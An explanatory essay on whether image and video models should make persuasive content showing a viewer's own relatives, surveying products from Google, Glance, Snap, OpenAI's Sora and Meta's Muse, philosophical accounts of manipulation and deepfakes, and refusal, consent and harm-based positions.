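# Should image and video models produce persuasive content featuring a viewer's own family members?

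## What the content is, who is involved and where it already appears

Persuasive content featuring a viewer's own family members is advertising, campaigning or any other appeal that shows the viewer their own child, partner or parent. Making it used to require filming or photographing relatives who agreed to take part. Image and video models can now use a single photograph to place a recognisable person in a scene that never happened. A father can watch his daughter, aged by thirty years, ask him why he never opened a pension. A woman can receive a hospice appeal delivered by a likeness of her late mother. The companies that train these models, and the businesses that build products on them, have to decide whether to produce this content, for whom and on what conditions.

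Content counts as persuasive if somebody made it to change what a viewer believes, buys, gives, votes for or does. Many generated family pictures have no such purpose. For example, when DelGaudio and Chaula (2026) introduced image and video generation on television sets in *Enjoy new ways to create, search and stream on Google TV*, they suggested prompts such as "Make my dad wear a ridiculous outfit" and a clip of a grandfather moonwalking in space. A picture can be persuasive even if the relative in it doesn't speak or plead. An image of a father in a jacket is persuasive if somebody made it to sell the jacket, though it may look the same as one made for another purpose.

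### The four roles

The viewer is the person somebody wants to persuade. The depicted relative is the member of the viewer's family whose likeness appears in the content. A likeness is the features by which others recognise a person, mainly face and voice. The requester is whoever asks for the content, which may be the viewer, another relative, an advertiser, a campaign or a stranger. The deployer is the business that builds a product on a model and decides who sees the output.

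The simplest commercial case involves four separate parties. A toy shop pays an advertising platform to show a mother her son playing with a train set. The shop is the requester and the platform is the deployer. Neither the mother nor her son has asked for the ad.

The question changes when the person requesting the content is also its viewer. Suppose a smoker asks for a clip of his daughter begging him to quit, and plays it every morning. He knows the clip is artificial, he chose the message and he can delete it, so the objection that somebody is manipulating him is much weaker. But his daughter is no better off than if someone else had requested it. The clip shows her saying things she may not think, and she may never find out about it.

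If the requester is the depicted relative, the concern shifts from consent to whether the viewer is misled. A son who generates a video of himself asking his parents for rent money has agreed to the use of his own face, but his parents may not know that the video is generated, and his story may not be true.

Other relatives are harder to classify. A wife might request a clip in which the couple's adult son pleads with her husband to stop drinking. She is neither the viewer nor the person shown. She may mean well and know both men better than any advertiser could, but she has no obvious authority to consent for either of them.

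A deployer can also request the content itself, as when a shopping service chooses which relative to show, in what scene and when. In that case, nobody in the family has asked for that particular image, whatever settings they accepted when they signed up.

### How a model reproduces a person

Older methods for putting a specific person into generated pictures needed several photographs and separate training for each face. Many current systems skip the training and use a reference image, a photo the user provides so that the output shows the same person.

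In rough outline, a part of the system called an encoder converts the photo into a long series of numbers that preserve much of what makes the face recognisable. The system converts the written prompt in a similar way. The model then builds a new picture in steps, using both sets of numbers to guide each one. Many systems start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The prompt largely determines the scene (a kitchen, a birthday, a new car), and the photo determines whose face is in it. Age, pose, clothing and lighting can change while the person stays recognisable. A video model does the same for a series of frames and keeps the face consistent between them.

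Voice cloning works in much the same way. An encoder extracts what distinguishes the speaker, such as pitch, timbre and accent, from a recording that may last only a few seconds, and a speech model then converts new text into speech with those qualities. The recording does not need to contain any of the words in the finished clip, so a voicemail greeting can be enough. This also allows a fraudster to phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice.

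None of these steps depends on who supplied the photo or recording, or on whether the person in it has heard of the service. This matters more for relatives than for most people, because the best collection of photographs of a child is usually on a parent's phone, and the parent is the person an advertiser would use the child's face to reach.

### Finding relatives without an upload

Until recently, the requester had to choose and supply a photo. Ars Technica's *Gemini can now create personalized AI images* (2026) noted that users of Google's image model Nano Banana 2 could already give it pictures of themselves or others. In April 2026, Google removed that step for people who connect their photo library to Gemini, its AI assistant. They do so through Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini use their data from other Google services. Android Central's *Easy as pie* dates the announcement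 to 16 April.

According to Li's *Gemini app using Personal Intelligence, Photos for tailored Nano Banana generation*, a user can ask Gemini for a claymation picture of "me and my family" doing a favourite activity. Gemini uses the labels on people and pets in the user's Google Photos library to select a matching picture, which then guides the image. A Sources button shows which photo it selected, and Google warns that the first choice may not be the one the user had in mind. PetaPixel's *Google Now Lets Gemini Generate Images From Your Google Photos* reports that labels such as "Family" also give the software information about relationships. A labelled library can therefore supply both a girl's face and her place in the family, whereas a model given only an ordinary reference photo of her cannot tell whether she is the requester's daughter or a neighbour's.

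Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers in the United States. On 29 June 2026, it extended the feature free of charge to all eligible users there (Sharon, 2026, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*). Sharon's examples involve pictures of the user, while the family prompts come from the April launch.

The account holder chooses whether to connect the photo library. Google states that it does not directly train its models on private photo libraries, though it does train on limited information such as prompts and responses. The husband, the teenager and the grandmother whose faces are labeled in the album have not opted in, and some of them may not have a Google account. None of the launch coverage describes a way for them to agree or object.

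Gemini's family pictures are still the user's own, made at the user's request, so they are mostly not persuasive content. Google's advertising business has moved closer to the same data, though. In October 2026, Sattelberg (2026) reported in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that Google would use data from both services to target ads at people who have Personal Intelligence switched on. This targeting affects which ads people see but does not put their relatives in them. Google now has the labelled photographs, the image model and the advertising business, and company policy, more than any technical obstacle, keeps them separate.

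### The household on the shopping screen

In October 2025, the American pay-television company DirecTV announced the nearest thing to a commercial product of this type, in partnership with Glance, a Google-backed AI shopping company. Glance (2025) promised screensavers that would let people shop from an idle television, starting in early 2026 on DirecTV's Gemini devices, which are unrelated to Google's Gemini assistant. Glance's chief executive, Naveen Tewari, said one attraction was that a viewer's partner could "reimagine themselves in the brand catalog" from the living room.

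Android Authority's *What's worse than ads on your TV?* (2025) described how DirecTV's planned service would work. The viewer scans a code on the television with a phone and uploads photos, and a 30-second generated video can include several of them. The screen shows the person in new clothes or among other goods. Because these goods are also generated, the service uses reverse image search to find similar real products, which the viewer buys on the phone. Engadget's *DirecTV will start replacing screensavers with AI-generated ads next year* added that viewers would be able to insert other people as well as themselves and change the person's outfit with the voice remote. Semafor's *DirecTV adds AI avatars to TV breaks for personalized shopping* (2025) reported that the avatars show users, their families and their pets.

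Glance's design only just meets the definition of persuasive content. The scenes are meant to lead to a purchase, and a mother who sees her son in a winter coat can order one like it within a minute or so. But no relative asks the viewer for anything, and Semafor noted that Glance was not yet marketing specific products in the scenes.

DirecTV's plan was weakest on permission. Semafor reported that users signal it by uploading photos of themselves. That is reasonable for a self-portrait, because the uploader is the person shown, but with a family photo, one person's upload counts as consent from everyone in the picture. Even attested consent, in which the uploader vouches for the others and nobody checks, would be stricter, because the uploader would at least be asked whether the others had agreed. Engadget and Android Authority also found it unclear whether customers would have to turn the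 screensaver on or could turn it off.

Whether the DirecTV version ever reached customers is unconfirmed. A year later, Glance launched on supported Android TV devices in the United States, India and Japan, where viewers have to choose it in place of Google's standard idle screen, according to EconoTimes' *Glance Brings Opt-In Shopping to Supported Android TV Devices in Three Markets* (2026). *Google & Glance bring shopping to Android TV screens* (Sugue, 2026) lists try-on pictures and simulated lifestyle scenes among its tools. Both articles list DirecTV as an existing distribution partner, but neither mentions avatars of family members. The family feature is therefore good evidence of what a company was willing to announce, but weak evidence that anyone has watched such content. The Android TV version is opt-in, but the person who changes the setting on a living-room television is not its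 only viewer.

### A user's own face in ads

On Snapchat, the viewer is meant to be the person shown. Its My Selfie feature uses a few photos of a user's face to let the user, their friends and Snap generate new pictures of them. 404 Media's *Snapchat Reserves the Right to Use AI-Generated Images of Your Face* (2024) reported that the feature's terms also covered advertising. PetaPixel's *Snapchat Can Use Images of Your Face in Ads* (2024) quoted the clause, under which a user's likeness might appear without payment in personalised ads "visible only to you". A setting called "See My Selfie in Ads" controlled this and was on by default.

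Accounts differ on whether Snap had used the clause by then. The company told 404 Media that it "currently does not use My Selfies in advertising" and was only reserving the right to do so. But 404 Media had found, through a Reddit post, what it described as an ad in which Snapchat showed a user their own likeness.

Users of My Selfie had accepted the terms, but they had opted in to the ads only in a weak sense, since they had to find a setting to opt out. Snap's support page told users to "only add images of yourself", and the published instructions included no other safeguard. In *Snapchat wants to put your AI generated face in its ads* (2024), Malwarebytes asked how Snap planned to check that users complied. If a woman uploads pictures of her sister, an ad meant to show the woman herself will instead show her sister, who has agreed to nothing.

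Snap has since changed its general terms. The version in force from 21 September (Snap, 2026) gives the company a licence to users' content that includes the "likeness or voice of anyone featured in it", for purposes such as operating and promoting its services. This would cover a brother in the background of a holiday video. Users of the AI features must not input material they lack permission to use, so protecting the brother's interests is again left to whoever filmed him. Snap's privacy page still lists My Selfies among its generative features, but it is unconfirmed whether the 2024 advertising clause is still in force.

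Advertisers can already pay to put viewers into branded scenes. Snap's *Introducing Sponsored AI Lenses* (April 2025) describes generated images that place users in an advertiser's setting, with Uber's Thanksgiving lens and Tinder's New Year lens as examples. Snap reported longer than average play times for both, based on internal data. Play time is weak evidence of what users bought or how they would respond to a spouse's face in place of their own.

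### A daughter who speaks from the future

The best-known film of this kind is *Without Consent: A Message from Ella*, released in 2023 by the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom to warn against careless use of children's pictures. In it, a couple in a cinema are surprised to see a generated version of their nine-year-old daughter as a grown woman on the screen. She confronts them with what could happen because of the photos of her they have posted online, and asks them directly to behave differently.

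The film is also fiction. Deutsche Telekom's *Deepfake spot raises awareness of the issue of "sharenting"* explains that it "stages and exaggerates" a social experiment that could have taken place. Ella is a child actress, and the producers used AI to age her image so that she could argue like an adult. The parents' shock is staged too, so it cannot show how real parents would react.

The campaign's award entry, D&AD's *Without Consent*, cites a survey in which two out of three parents said they had changed their opinion about posting pictures of their children, and 55% said they would conceal their children's identity in future. These are the campaign's own figures, and the entry gives no sample size, question wording or comparison group. Even a well-run survey of the film's audience would not measure the effect of seeing one's own relative, because the parents were watching somebody else's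 daughter. An experiment to measure that effect would have to show each parent their own child and compare the result with the same appeal from a stranger's child.

### Three views

People who want a rule for such content can take one of three positions.

The refusal view is that models should decline to show a viewer's relatives persuading that viewer, whoever asks and whatever the cause.

The consent view is that the content is acceptable if the depicted relative has agreed to it. Partial precedents include the permission systems OpenAI built for its video app Sora and Meta built for its own products.

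Under the harm view, models should allow the content by default, and companies and courts should stop only uses that deceive or injure someone.

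## The case for refusing

Nobody appears to argue that models should always refuse to produce persuasive content featuring a viewer's family members. The philosophers who object most firmly to generated likenesses would drop the objection if the person shown had agreed, and the writers most worried about manipulation have not asked for a ban on showing family members. China bans virtual family members, but only for minors. Anyone defending refusal in all cases has to combine arguments that others made for different purposes.

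One argument for refusing is that the content may manipulate the viewer. Another is that it makes a relative appear to say things they never said. Each argument can apply without the other, since a daughter's consent doesn't prevent a clip from manipulating her father, and a clip that fails to sway him can still wrong her.

### Attachment as a lever

One argument for refusing is that influence which works equally well for sound and unsound messages is manipulation, and a model should not supply it. A father who sees a video of his daughter crying reacts before he considers why. He would react in much the same way whether she wanted him to open a sensible pension or buy overpriced life insurance, so someone using the video to persuade him needs neither a good product nor a true claim.

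It is plausible that a relative's likeness makes content more persuasive. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, draw on older research that lists the communicator's trustworthiness and the power to arouse emotion among the things that make persuasion work. They worry about companion chatbots that win a user's trust over time and then use it to sell or campaign. A relative's likeness comes with trust that the real relative built over years. Experiments are needed to measure how much that trust adds, and there is reason not to assume the effect is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power.

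The moral half is harder to establish, because much acceptable influence also appeals to emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for an interview as examples. Anyone defending refusal therefore needs an account of manipulation that separates fair emotional appeals from unfair ones.

### Whether a label ends the manipulation

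*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by examining what was affecting the decision. Methods include lying and covertly inducing guilt or temptation. The weaknesses include biases that most people share and the particular fears and hopes of one person.

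This plainly covers a mother who mistakes a generated video of her son for a real one, but it is less clear whether it still applies when the video is labelled. Susser and colleagues hold that openly guilting someone is at most a failed attempt at manipulation, because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can allow for it when they decide. On this view, a mother has made her own decision if she sees the label, realises that a toy shop is using her son to sell to her, and buys the train set anyway.

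But a label usually discloses less than that. She learns from the words "AI-generated" that a model made the video, but not that the platform tried versions with her son, her husband and her mother and kept the one she watched longest, or that it waited for an evening when her son was away. She could not easily find this out, so on the hidden-influence account a labelled video can still manipulate her. The natural remedy, though, would be fuller disclosure, which is a much milder step than refusal.

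The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He does this openly, yet most people would call it manipulative. In another of Klenk's examples, an expert in online targeting sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is getting them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

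Klenk also objects, without relying on examples, that if manipulation ends once the target notices it, then whether an advertiser has manipulated someone depends on how alert that person was. People who fail to notice would then seem partly at fault, and governments would be tempted to train viewers when they should be restraining advertisers. He quotes Allen Wood, who finds the idea that advertising manipulates people without deceiving them "more appalling than reassuring".

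Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator picks a method of getting someone to do something without caring whether it shows them any reason to do it. The labelled video fits this description well. An insurer that uses a daughter's face because it raises sales would have used it whether or not it helped her father understand the policy, and adding a label does not make the insurer any more careful.

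The account has two drawbacks for someone defending refusal. First, Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. Second, the account depends on the requester's attitude. A pension adviser might show a man a clip of his daughter at sixty because she would have to support him if he saved nothing, which is a reason to save. Another adviser might request the identical clip only because it helps sell pensions. Only the second adviser would be manipulating the father, but a model would receive the same request from both.

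Robert Noggle's account is easier to apply to the content itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, attention to something that hardly bears on the choice, or a choice against one's better judgement. A useful test is therefore how much the relative has to do with the decision. A daughter has a great deal to do with whether her father smokes, and a boy has something to do with the choice of a train set he would play with. But he has nothing to do with which company should insure his mother's car, and an advertisement that shows him in the passenger seat draws her attention away from price and cover.

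Generated pleas can also mislead viewers, even on relevant subjects. When a real daughter begs her father to stop smoking, he learns that she is frightened and that she minds enough to risk a quarrel. A generated plea produces the same feeling in him but tells him nothing about her. A label identifying the plea as generated corrects his belief, but his feelings may not change. Klenk describes a Twitter user who knows that radicals are trying to provoke her and still comes away resentful. This is the best reason to think that a label does not end the manipulation, but it rests on a psychological claim that needs testing with depictions of relatives in particular.

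### "Think of your children"

Families have always appealed to one another's family ties, and nobody proposes to stop a wife from telling her husband to think of his children. Some of these appeals are manipulative, as Barnhill's example shows, and their familiarity does not excuse them. But relatives have a standing that strangers lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Unlike a toy shop, a wife lives with the consequences of her husband's drinking and sees him every day, and he can answer her back.

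That reply works against advertisers, campaigns and strangers. It works much less well against a wife who requests a clip of the couple's adult son pleading with her husband, because she clearly has standing in the matter. A good cause would also count in her favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as natural and common the view that manipulation is presumptively wrong but that a sufficiently important benefit can outweigh the wrong. However, she usually has a better option, which is to ask her son to talk to his father.

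Advertisers also cast actors as families, and a child actor at a breakfast table may remind a viewer of her own son. Showing her actual son is therefore different only in degree as a form of manipulation, although she has no history with the actor and her feelings about her son come from her own memories of him. The difference is greater for the person on the screen, because an actor has agreed to the part and is playing someone else.

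The argument about the viewer hardly applies to a smoker who requests a clip of his daughter to help himself quit. Philosophers disagree about whether it is even slightly wrong to manipulate a friend into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner, and the smoker's case is milder because he is manipulating himself. If a model should refuse him, the reason has to concern his daughter.

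### Words the relative never said

In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that people have an interest in having sole authority over what their face and voice appear to do. A deepfake is a synthetic recording or picture of a real person, and Kirkpatrick thinks it forces that person to "speak" or "act" without their will. He compares it to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50 and means to pay, but B steals A's chequebook, forges the signature and pays himself exactly £50. B has wronged A even though the debt was real and the amount correct, because only A had the authority to write that cheque.

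The comparison fits families because many generated appeals would match what the relative really thinks. The smoker's daughter may well want him to quit. Even if the clip represents her opinion accurately, she doesn't get to decide whether to tell him, when, or in what words. She may have concluded that pleading only makes him smoke more.

The comparison with forgery also explains why the wrong does not depend on deception. A forger who admits the forgery has still used a signature that wasn't his, and Kirkpatrick concludes that neither a disclaimer nor a watermark makes up for using someone's face without permission. The wrong does not depend on a sale either. The right of publicity, a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, face or voice, covers only part of a person's interest in controlling their likeness, because it generally rests on economic claims. Kirkpatrick thinks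 the wrong can occur even if nobody ever sees the result, just as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner without breaking anything.

He built the argument around pornographic deepfakes that nobody else could ever see, and he concedes that even there people's intuitions reach a stalemate. Most people will feel less strongly about a generated video of a daughter asking her father to give up cigarettes. But unlike his private cases, family appeals have an audience, and the viewer is the person with whom the relative may most want to choose their own words. A son may have decided years ago never to mention his father's drinking. Once the father has watched a clip of the son asking him to stop, the subject is open between them, and the son has to endorse or disown a plea he never made, even if both of them know that a model produced it.

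de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, locates the wrong elsewhere, in portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. One of the article's examples is a husband who makes a deepfake of his wife as a guest on a famous late-night show. She is not deceived by it, so what matters is whether she minds. De Ruiter also considers whether other viewers are misled and what the maker intended, and would accept a deepfake made with consent, or at least without the person's known, foreseeable or probable disapproval.

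De Ruiter and Kirkpatrick disagree about harmless gifts. A granddaughter who makes a clip of her grandfather moonwalking passes de Ruiter's test if he is someone who would laugh at it. On Kirkpatrick's stricter view, she needed his permission because she used his face as raw material. Kirkpatrick's argument would therefore rule out most surprise birthday videos, whether or not they persuade anyone. De Ruiter's test gives the refusal view a more useful boundary, since people are much more likely to object to a video of them making a plea they never made than to one of them doing a silly dance.

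Relatives put words in one another's mouths without any technology, as when someone says "Your mother would be heartbroken" or an uncle does an impression of Grandad at Christmas. Kirkpatrick responds by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A painter or satirist interprets the subject through their own skill, whereas a deepfake uses data from the subject's face to create a performance that appears to be the subject's own. This distinction is easy to apply to the uncle's impression but harder to apply to a claymation family generated from real photographs, because the system used the relatives' faces, yet nobody would mistake the clay figure's performance for something Grandma did.

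Both philosophers hold that consent removes the wrong. Kirkpatrick says that a person can consent even to a deepfake that will harm them, and he welcomes uses such as restoring the voices of people who can no longer speak. A daughter who has freely agreed to appear in the clip therefore has no complaint of this kind. When she has agreed, a defender of refusal can rely only on the argument about the viewer and any case for a fixed rule.

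### Why a rule might beat judgement

A model receives a photograph and a sentence or two, which may not reveal the requester's purpose or the family's circumstances. A request to show a girl asking her mother to come home may come from an aunt planning a reunion or from a violent husband whose wife has fled. The girl may also have died last year. The model could ask for an explanation, but a dangerous requester has a strong motive to prepare a convincing one.

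Wrongly making a video can also do more harm than wrongly refusing to make one. If the aunt is refused, she loses a video but can still telephone her sister. A model that makes the husband's video may help bring a frightened woman back to him, and the company that trained it will probably never hear about it. Even less serious mistakes of this kind can leave a father and son not speaking.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that a precautionary approach is necessary because people cannot review the vast number of exchanges between users and AI systems. They also acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence while shaming a client about their body. Similarly, a generated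 video of a viewer's daughter could show her crying as she recites accurate figures on lung cancer. However, the paper is mainly about text, and it proposes measures such as testing models and training classifiers to spot manipulation, but no rule about relatives.

The case for a rule is strongest where no person chooses the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tests many versions of a page and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes. The algorithm may settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. An advertising platform with access to family photographs could take that care by keeping relatives' faces out of the versions it tests.

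Yet a model's lack of information about the viewer's family is a reason against a rule as well as for it. A requester who has been refused once can describe the viewer's daughter as "a girl of nine", so the rule would stop honest requesters more often than dishonest ones. Burtell and Woodside considered prohibition among several responses to AI persuasion and concluded that none would be completely effective. An imperfect rule is more useful for deployers that already have the relationship in their records, such as a photo service whose albums have family labels, because they can't claim not to know about it.

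### The versions that survive

Refusing to depict relatives at all would block a video of a grandfather moonwalking or a birthday video, neither of which is persuasive content. Refusing only persuasive content would still stop a cousin from making a clip of Grandma inviting everyone to a reunion. The model would also need information about why someone wants a picture, which may not be clear from the picture itself.

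It is easier to defend refusing only when the relative's likeness asks, begs or warns the viewer to do something. In those cases the argument from borrowed words is strongest and the viewer's attachment is most exposed, and the appeal is usually visible in the prompt or script. This rule would still block the reunion invitation, but it would allow the dance, the birthday video and the son in a winter coat on a shopping screen. It would miss silent appeals, such as a child staring into the camera beside an empty plate. Extending it to looks and gestures would bring back the case-by-case judgement it was meant to replace.

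Consent narrows the rule further. If the smoker asks for the clip and his daughter has agreed to it, neither argument gives a reason to refuse. If she has agreed but an insurer is asking, she has no complaint, but her father still has the one Klenk describes. The case for refusing is therefore strongest when an outsider wants to show a relative urging something on a viewer who never asked for the clip, and it can apply even if the relative consents.

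If a platform used a daughter's likeness to recommend an insurer to her father, it would need her agreement only once and could then try a hundred versions of her on him. A daughter who accepted a fee to make the same recommendation, as she is free to do, would have to speak to him herself and could drop the subject when she saw his reaction.

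## The case for allowing it when the relative has agreed

On the consent view, using someone's likeness is wrong because it is done without permission, so permission removes the wrong, as Kirkpatrick and de Ruiter both accept. Consent often makes this kind of difference. For example, a surgeon who cuts a patient open is usually committing assault unless the patient has agreed to it.

Supporters can also argue that a refusal stops the relative from helping. Suppose the smoker's daughter works abroad, badly wants him to quit, and would gladly lend her face and voice to a clip he can play every morning. Refusing to make the clip would prevent her from helping him this way without protecting her from anything. Actors license their faces to companies they have no connection with, and it would be odd if she could lend hers to an insurer's national campaign but not to a clip for her own father.

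A rule based on consent is also easier to apply. It is hard for a model to predict whether an appeal would manipulate a particular father, but somebody can ask his daughter whether she agreed to it. How much weight her agreement deserves depends on what she knew when she gave it and whether she could have refused.

### What makes agreement valid

Agreement usually counts only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, is free to refuse, has a particular use in mind and can later withdraw. Medicine, research ethics and data protection law all rely on some version of these conditions. Each is harder to meet when the person asking lives with them.

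A husband who asks his wife whether he can use her picture "for an AI thing" has told her almost nothing about what she would be agreeing to. She needs to know who will watch the clip, what she will appear to ask that person to do, and who gains if they do it. He may not know himself, because the model may write her lines and a platform may then try other versions of them. She may also ask him fewer questions than she would ask a company, because she assumes he has thought it through.

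Of the conditions for consent, freedom is the hardest to meet within a family. Refusing a husband is harder than refusing a stranger because it may start an argument. An elderly mother who relies on her son for lifts to the hospital may agree to almost anything he suggests. Treating all consent given under such pressure as invalid would be too strict, since relatives often do each other favours half-willingly. A more workable test is whether the person would lose something they depend on by saying no. A wife who agrees because she is tired of discussing it has still consented, but one who agrees because she is afraid of her husband has not.

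Agreement also covers only some uses. A brother who lets his sister put him in a Christmas card hasn't agreed to be shown asking their parents for money. Relatives rarely spell out such limits because they expect each other to know them. That works tolerably well when the sister chooses the scenes, but much less well when a shopping service does.

Finally, withdrawing consent has to make existing clips unavailable as well as prevent new ones. Otherwise, a father will still see clips of his daughter pleading with him every morning after she has changed her mind. In a shared home, withdrawing may also mean a second awkward conversation, and it can't undo what the viewer has already heard.

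Young children and the dead cannot meet these conditions, so the question is whether anyone else can agree on their behalf.

### When the requester vouches for everyone

When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, it restricted uploads of pictures showing a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. It relaxed the restriction the following spring, announcing in *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) that people could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that they had the right to upload the photo and that everyone in it had consented.

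A son who wanted a video of his mother would therefore have uploaded her photo, stated that she agreed and written a prompt. OpenAI applied tighter limits to these videos than to videos of people who had registered their own likeness, and tighter limits still if the picture showed a child or anyone who looked young. It put a watermark on every such video that a user shared. It did not describe any step for notifying the mother.

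Asking users to attest that their relative has agreed has some value. It may make an honest son realise that he hasn't asked his mother, and it gives the company grounds to close a dishonest son's account. It also suits a grandmother who would happily agree in person but would never register with a video app. However, a son who feels sure that his mother "wouldn't mind" can attest in good faith without speaking to her. Even if he did ask, his statement doesn't show whether she has heard the script. The watermark doesn't help, because it shows his father that a model made the video but not whether she agreed to it.

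OpenAI's tighter limits on uploaded photos suggest that it trusted the user's word less than a registration. It is unknown how often users' statements were true, and there was little time to find out, because Sora closed on 26 April, less than five weeks after the announcement.

### When relatives answer for themselves

Sora's registration system came closer to verified consent. A user could create a "character" from their own face and voice. OpenAI's launch announcement described a short, one-time video and audio recording in the app that confirmed the user's identity and captured their likeness. The owner then decided who could use the character. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), owners could revoke that access at any time, and could see and delete any video containing their character, including drafts by other people. They could also control details of the character's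 appearance, such as having it always wear a fedora. By March 2026 they could also turn on stricter settings that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

For the smoker's daughter, this would have been much better than relying on her father's word. He could not have made a character of her from an old photograph, because she had to take part in the recording. Access to drafts also mattered, because a clip made for a single viewer may not be posted.

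Meta runs a similar system for its assistant, Meta AI, and for Vibes, its app for generated videos. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, a person takes a photo of themselves in the app, can add three more photos and a voice recording, and then chooses who may use the result: only themselves, followers they approve, all followers they follow back, or everyone. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists almost the same four choices for the pets and invented characters that Sora later allowed.

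Someone who wants to include a relative can also send them a request. If the relative doesn't have the app, the request invites them to download it and create a likeness. Once the relative accepts, the requester gets a notice and can add them to a scene by typing their username. Meta doesn't mention a notice for declined requests in its instructions. That may make it a little easier to ignore a request from someone in the same home, although the requester can still ask in person.

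Meta's deletion rules are also easier on families than they may look. A woman can delete a draft that includes her without Meta notifying the person who made it, though Meta does tell users that this may be why a draft has disappeared. If she deletes a public video, Meta notifies its creator. If she unfollows or blocks her brother, or deletes her likeness altogether, he can no longer make new videos of her, but his old ones remain until she deletes them.

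Both companies let the depicted person review a video after it was made. That is usually soon enough for a joke but may be too late for a plea, because the father can watch the draft on his wife's phone before his daughter opens the app to review it. A service that allowed persuasive content could hold each clip until the person in it has watched and approved it, but neither company described such a step.

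The larger gap is that Meta's four options determine who may use a likeness, but not for what purpose. A man who lets his sister use his likeness for birthday videos has also made it possible for her to show him asking their parents for a loan. On Sora, the owner of a likeness had somewhat more control over how it appeared, but asking to wear a fedora or to be kept out of embarrassing scenes would not have prevented a video of them politely requesting money. Verified consent in this form is good evidence that the relative agreed to some use of their likeness, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to a particular appeal.

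### When silence counts as agreement

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image model called Muse Image. A user could type @ and the name of an Instagram account, and the model would use that account's photos to put the person in a new picture. Meta treated adults with public accounts as willing unless they had opted out. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) described how a CNET reporter used the feature to put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute. Meta didn't notify the colleague, who found out only when somebody told her.

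Meta said that it automatically excluded private accounts and those of users under 18, and that adults could opt out with "just a couple clicks", according to Dawn's *Meta's new AI tool can use your pictures to create content* (2026). Yona described more steps in *Meta's Muse AI Has Opted In Your Public Instagram Photos*. The control was missing from the desktop site, so users had to open the mobile app, find "Sharing and reuse" in the settings and turn off separate switches for posts and reels. Yona added that opting out would not delete pictures that other people had already made, but the law firm CMS wrote in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that it was unclear what would happen to them.

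Silence of this kind meets almost none of the conditions for valid agreement. People who had never heard of the feature could not make an informed choice about it or refuse it. They also could not have agreed to it by posting publicly, because it was a new use of photos they had been sharing for years, as Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Washington Examiner (*Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026).

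Under the default, a father could have tagged his adult daughter without telling her, and a stranger could have tagged her to make a picture aimed at her father. The exclusion for minors applied to accounts, but children's faces often appear on other people's accounts. A mother's public account, for example, may contain hundreds of pictures of her son.

Meta's AI image generation feature drew objections from groups that rarely campaign together. *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, from the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked Congress to require affirmative consent before companies use anyone's likeness in AI products. Privacy International complained that AI companies treat people's images as raw material, and the talent agency CAA urged Meta to make protection the default, according to Tubefilter (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told all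 Instagram users, not just its members, to opt out. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that the independent Australian MP Allegra Spender said she was "really worried" and opted out herself.

Meta at first defended the feature by citing its protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who leads the division that built it, told Axios that the company was considering its next steps (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*). Meta removed the feature on 10 July. An update to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) said that the company had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, reported that SAG-AFTRA welcomed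 the decision.

The critics mostly asked for an opt-in, and few if any wanted an end to generated likenesses, so the episode supports the consent view over the refusal view. The evidence is limited, though, because three days of public complaints by advocacy groups and performers about a large company don't show how people feel about appearing in pictures made by a sister or a husband.

Removing the feature also changed less for families than for strangers, because relatives usually have plenty of photos of each other to upload. Tutor (2026), in *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, pointed out that the feature had mainly made an existing ability easier to use. Muse Image remained available, and PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, noted that users could still give it photos of a specific person to work from.

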